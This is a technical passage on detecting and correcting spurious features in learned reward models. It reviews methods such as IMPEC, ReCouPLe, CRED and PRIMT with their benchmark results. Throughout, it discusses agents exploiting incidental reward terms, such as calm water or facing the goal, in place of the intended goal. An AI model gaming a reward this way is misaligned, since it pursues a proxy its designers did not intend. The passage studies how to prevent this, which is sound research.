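The first run alone would not distinguish the two learned rewards, because it earns reward under both. Doubling the time spent facing does distinguish them, because only the per-step reward grows. Turning away also distinguishes them, because it cancels the potential-based reward but not the per-step reward. The last run checks that arrival still earns reward without the feature that usually accompanies it.

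If the return does grow with time, the growth per step is the number to compare with the task's thresholds. At 0.2 per step, facing would be far too attractive in a task that gives a reward of 1 on arrival and then ends. Repeating the test at several distances and speeds also helps, because a neural network may treat a parked car differently from a moving one. Its outputs for such unusual states may be nearly arbitrary, but a trained agent that reaches those states will still receive them as reward.

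### Choosing comparisons that break the correlation

If a judge compares these runs, the program can also repair the reward by refitting it to the comparisons. When nobody suspects a feature, however, the program has to find informative comparisons by itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this called Confusing Minigrid.

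It has six small grid tasks. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so the water is calm when the agent succeeds, but stopping anywhere else would calm it too. In the other three, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90 per cent of training environments but not in the tests. Poor runs make up at most a tenth of the data, as they might where failures are expensive.

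Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of trajectories instead of separate pairs. A judge compares each new trajectory with a few already on the list until its place is clear, and the program then infers how it ranks against all the others. Ranking 30 trajectories takes at most 119 comparisons and yields 435 labelled pairs. One wrong answer can misplace a trajectory and mislabel many pairs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be a problem.

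To choose the next trajectory, IMPEC draws $M$ versions of the reward network that are all plausible given the labels so far. It estimates how much it would learn from the rank $\psi$ of a trajectory:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{\psi} P(\psi \mid \theta_i)\,\log\frac{P(\psi \mid \theta_i)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} P(\psi \mid \theta_j)}$$

Here $P(\psi \mid \theta_i)$ is the probability of that rank according to network $i$. Suppose one of two networks relies on the agent's position and the other on the water. An agent that stands still far from the goal ranks last under one and first under the other, and the formula gives $\log 2$, or 0.69. If both networks confidently give a trajectory the same rank, the formula gives 0.

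The table compares IMPEC with ordinary preference learning for the same number of comparisons. It gives the average and standard deviation of the true return over five repeats, along with the p-value, which is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the methods were equally good.

| Task | Ordinary method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room (water) | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
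| Moving obstacles (water) | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava (water) | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava (goal position) | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key (colour) | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door (position) | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

IMPEC did better on average in every task, but only one result had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the method had no effect, about 6 per cent of studies with six independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower. The standard deviations in the water tasks are large because the ordinary method sometimes learned the right goal and sometimes learned the calm water instead.

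In a follow-up with 25 repeats, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method failed six times (p = 0.08). IMPEC also failed six times without the ranking, so most of any benefit may come from the ranking. The ordinary method became about as consistent as IMPEC when it had 1,500 comparisons instead of 300. More labels could help here because the data included some runs that broke the correlation.

### Asking people for their reasons

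A judge who prefers one run to another usually knows why, but an ordinary label doesn't record the reason. In 2024, Peng and others asked judges which features mattered to their choice, but their method needs a list of features in advance. ReCouPLe, a method from Hwang and colleagues, lets the judge give a reason in words, such as "the cube is larger".

A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a network that the program trains turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$ of the same length. ReCouPLe then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

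$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Both $\phi_\parallel$ and the remainder, $\phi_\perp$, contribute to the reward. Training pushes the contribution of $\phi_\parallel$ to account for the label and that of $\phi_\perp$ to be equal for both trajectories. If $\phi_\perp$ encodes the cube's colour, colour can then no longer explain the preference.

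Hwang and colleagues trained the reward on two tasks at once and tested it with the cubes' colours swapped. The table shows the percentage of labels the reward predicted correctly.

| Task and input | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up, measurements | 60 | 82 |
| Placing, measurements | 82 | 94 |
| Picking up, camera images | 17 | 71 |
| Pushing, camera images | 67 | 99 |

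Reasons still helped when only a quarter of the labels had one, and accuracy on picking up from measurements was 78 per cent. Varying the wording raised accuracy from 82 to 87 per cent. With 2,000 labels per task, accuracy reached 91 per cent, compared with 69 per cent without reasons. In the pushing task with a misleading background, a variant of the method raised accuracy from 23 to 79 per cent. In a version with four tasks, accuracy on one of them, pulling, fell from 91 to 86 per cent.

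These are the largest improvements in accuracy among the recent methods for robots, but the conditions were favourable. A program wrote the reasons, so they were always relevant, and all tests were in simulation with three repeats. The design also helped, because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, and the backgrounds were reversed between tasks, so no single colour could stand for "larger" in all of them. If every task had used a large red cube, the network could probably have learned to place redness along the direction of the reason.

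### Generating the missing trajectories

Other methods create new trajectories for the judge. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) starts from several rewards that all fit the labels so far. The method, described further in *CRED* (2026), trains a policy on each reward and asks the judge to compare the most informative trajectories. It also changes the environment to bring out the differences. In the car example, one reward would make the car drive to the goal and another would make it park facing the goal, so a single answer would distinguish the two rewards. Tung, Hayes and Roncone report better learned rewards in a grid world and in route planning on real street maps.

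*PRIMT* (2025) uses a language model to make a small change to a preferred trajectory, such as adding a brief hesitation before a robot grasps a cube. If the edit makes the run worse and changes nothing else, the difference in judgement has to come from the edited steps. This directly addresses the problem of credit assignment. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* warns that, in text, rewriting one quality of an answer can accidentally alter incidental features as well, which is one reason it also trains on pairs labelled as ties.

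The best evidence from physical robots supports adding failed runs. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared four sources of failed runs for correcting Robometer: a person guiding the arm by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of a person doing the task with bare hands, and a simulation of the scene. All four made the trained robots more successful on average. Guiding the arm worked only slightly better than the other three, even though it takes the most time.

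In one failed attempt at pouring, the original Robometer scored progress at 0.77 because the cup was moving, while a person scored it at 0.4. A reward corrected with hand-guided failures ended close to the person's score. The reward corrected with simulated failures still scored that run much as the original had, yet robots trained on it poured successfully in 60 per cent of trials, up from 35. Tests on recordings identified the one badly broken reward but could not reliably rank the others.

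### Removing, rewriting or keeping the term

There are three options for dealing with an incidental term once someone has found it. The most obvious is to remove it, which makes sense when the feature has no value in itself and the agent can learn without the hint. But deleting the term from a finished reward can make the reward worse. In the earlier example, four pairs of weights for facing and for being at the goal fitted the same labels. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.1, deleting the facing term leaves a usable reward for being at the goal. If they are 0.25 and 0, it leaves no reward at all, and if they are 0.5 and −0.5, it leaves a penalty for arriving.

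Withholding the feature and refitting the reward is safer. In that example, the weight for being at the goal would then be 0.5, the correct value. A neural network might still reconstruct the car's bearing from its position and orientation, so the inspection has to be repeated. Withholding features also fails if the reward misuses a feature it needs, as happened when Tien and colleagues removed distractors from the feeding task.

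The designer can replace the per-step reward for facing the goal with $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where the potential $\Phi$ is higher when the car faces the goal. This keeps some of the hint without changing which policy is best, even if walls move or the car starts somewhere else. The potential must be zero when a run ends at the goal, and $\gamma$ must match the discount factor used in training.

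Rewriting the hint as a potential may weaken it. For the planner that looks five steps ahead in a long corridor, a per-step reward favours plans in which the car faces the goal throughout, whereas a potential favours plans in which it faces the goal at the end, including some that begin by turning away. A potential based on distance would guide this planner better. Rewriting cannot work for language models that receive one score per answer, because potential-based shaping cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question.

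Keeping the term is reasonable if it speeds up learning and stays well below the threshold in every task where anyone will use the reward. Removing it could also damage a reward that works. The case for keeping it is stronger if people keep labelling new behaviour during training, since they may notice when the agent begins to exploit the term. But the margin has to allow for changes in the task. The small bonus that helped the short-sighted planner could make standing still the better choice if a new obstacle forced the car into a long detour facing away from its goal.
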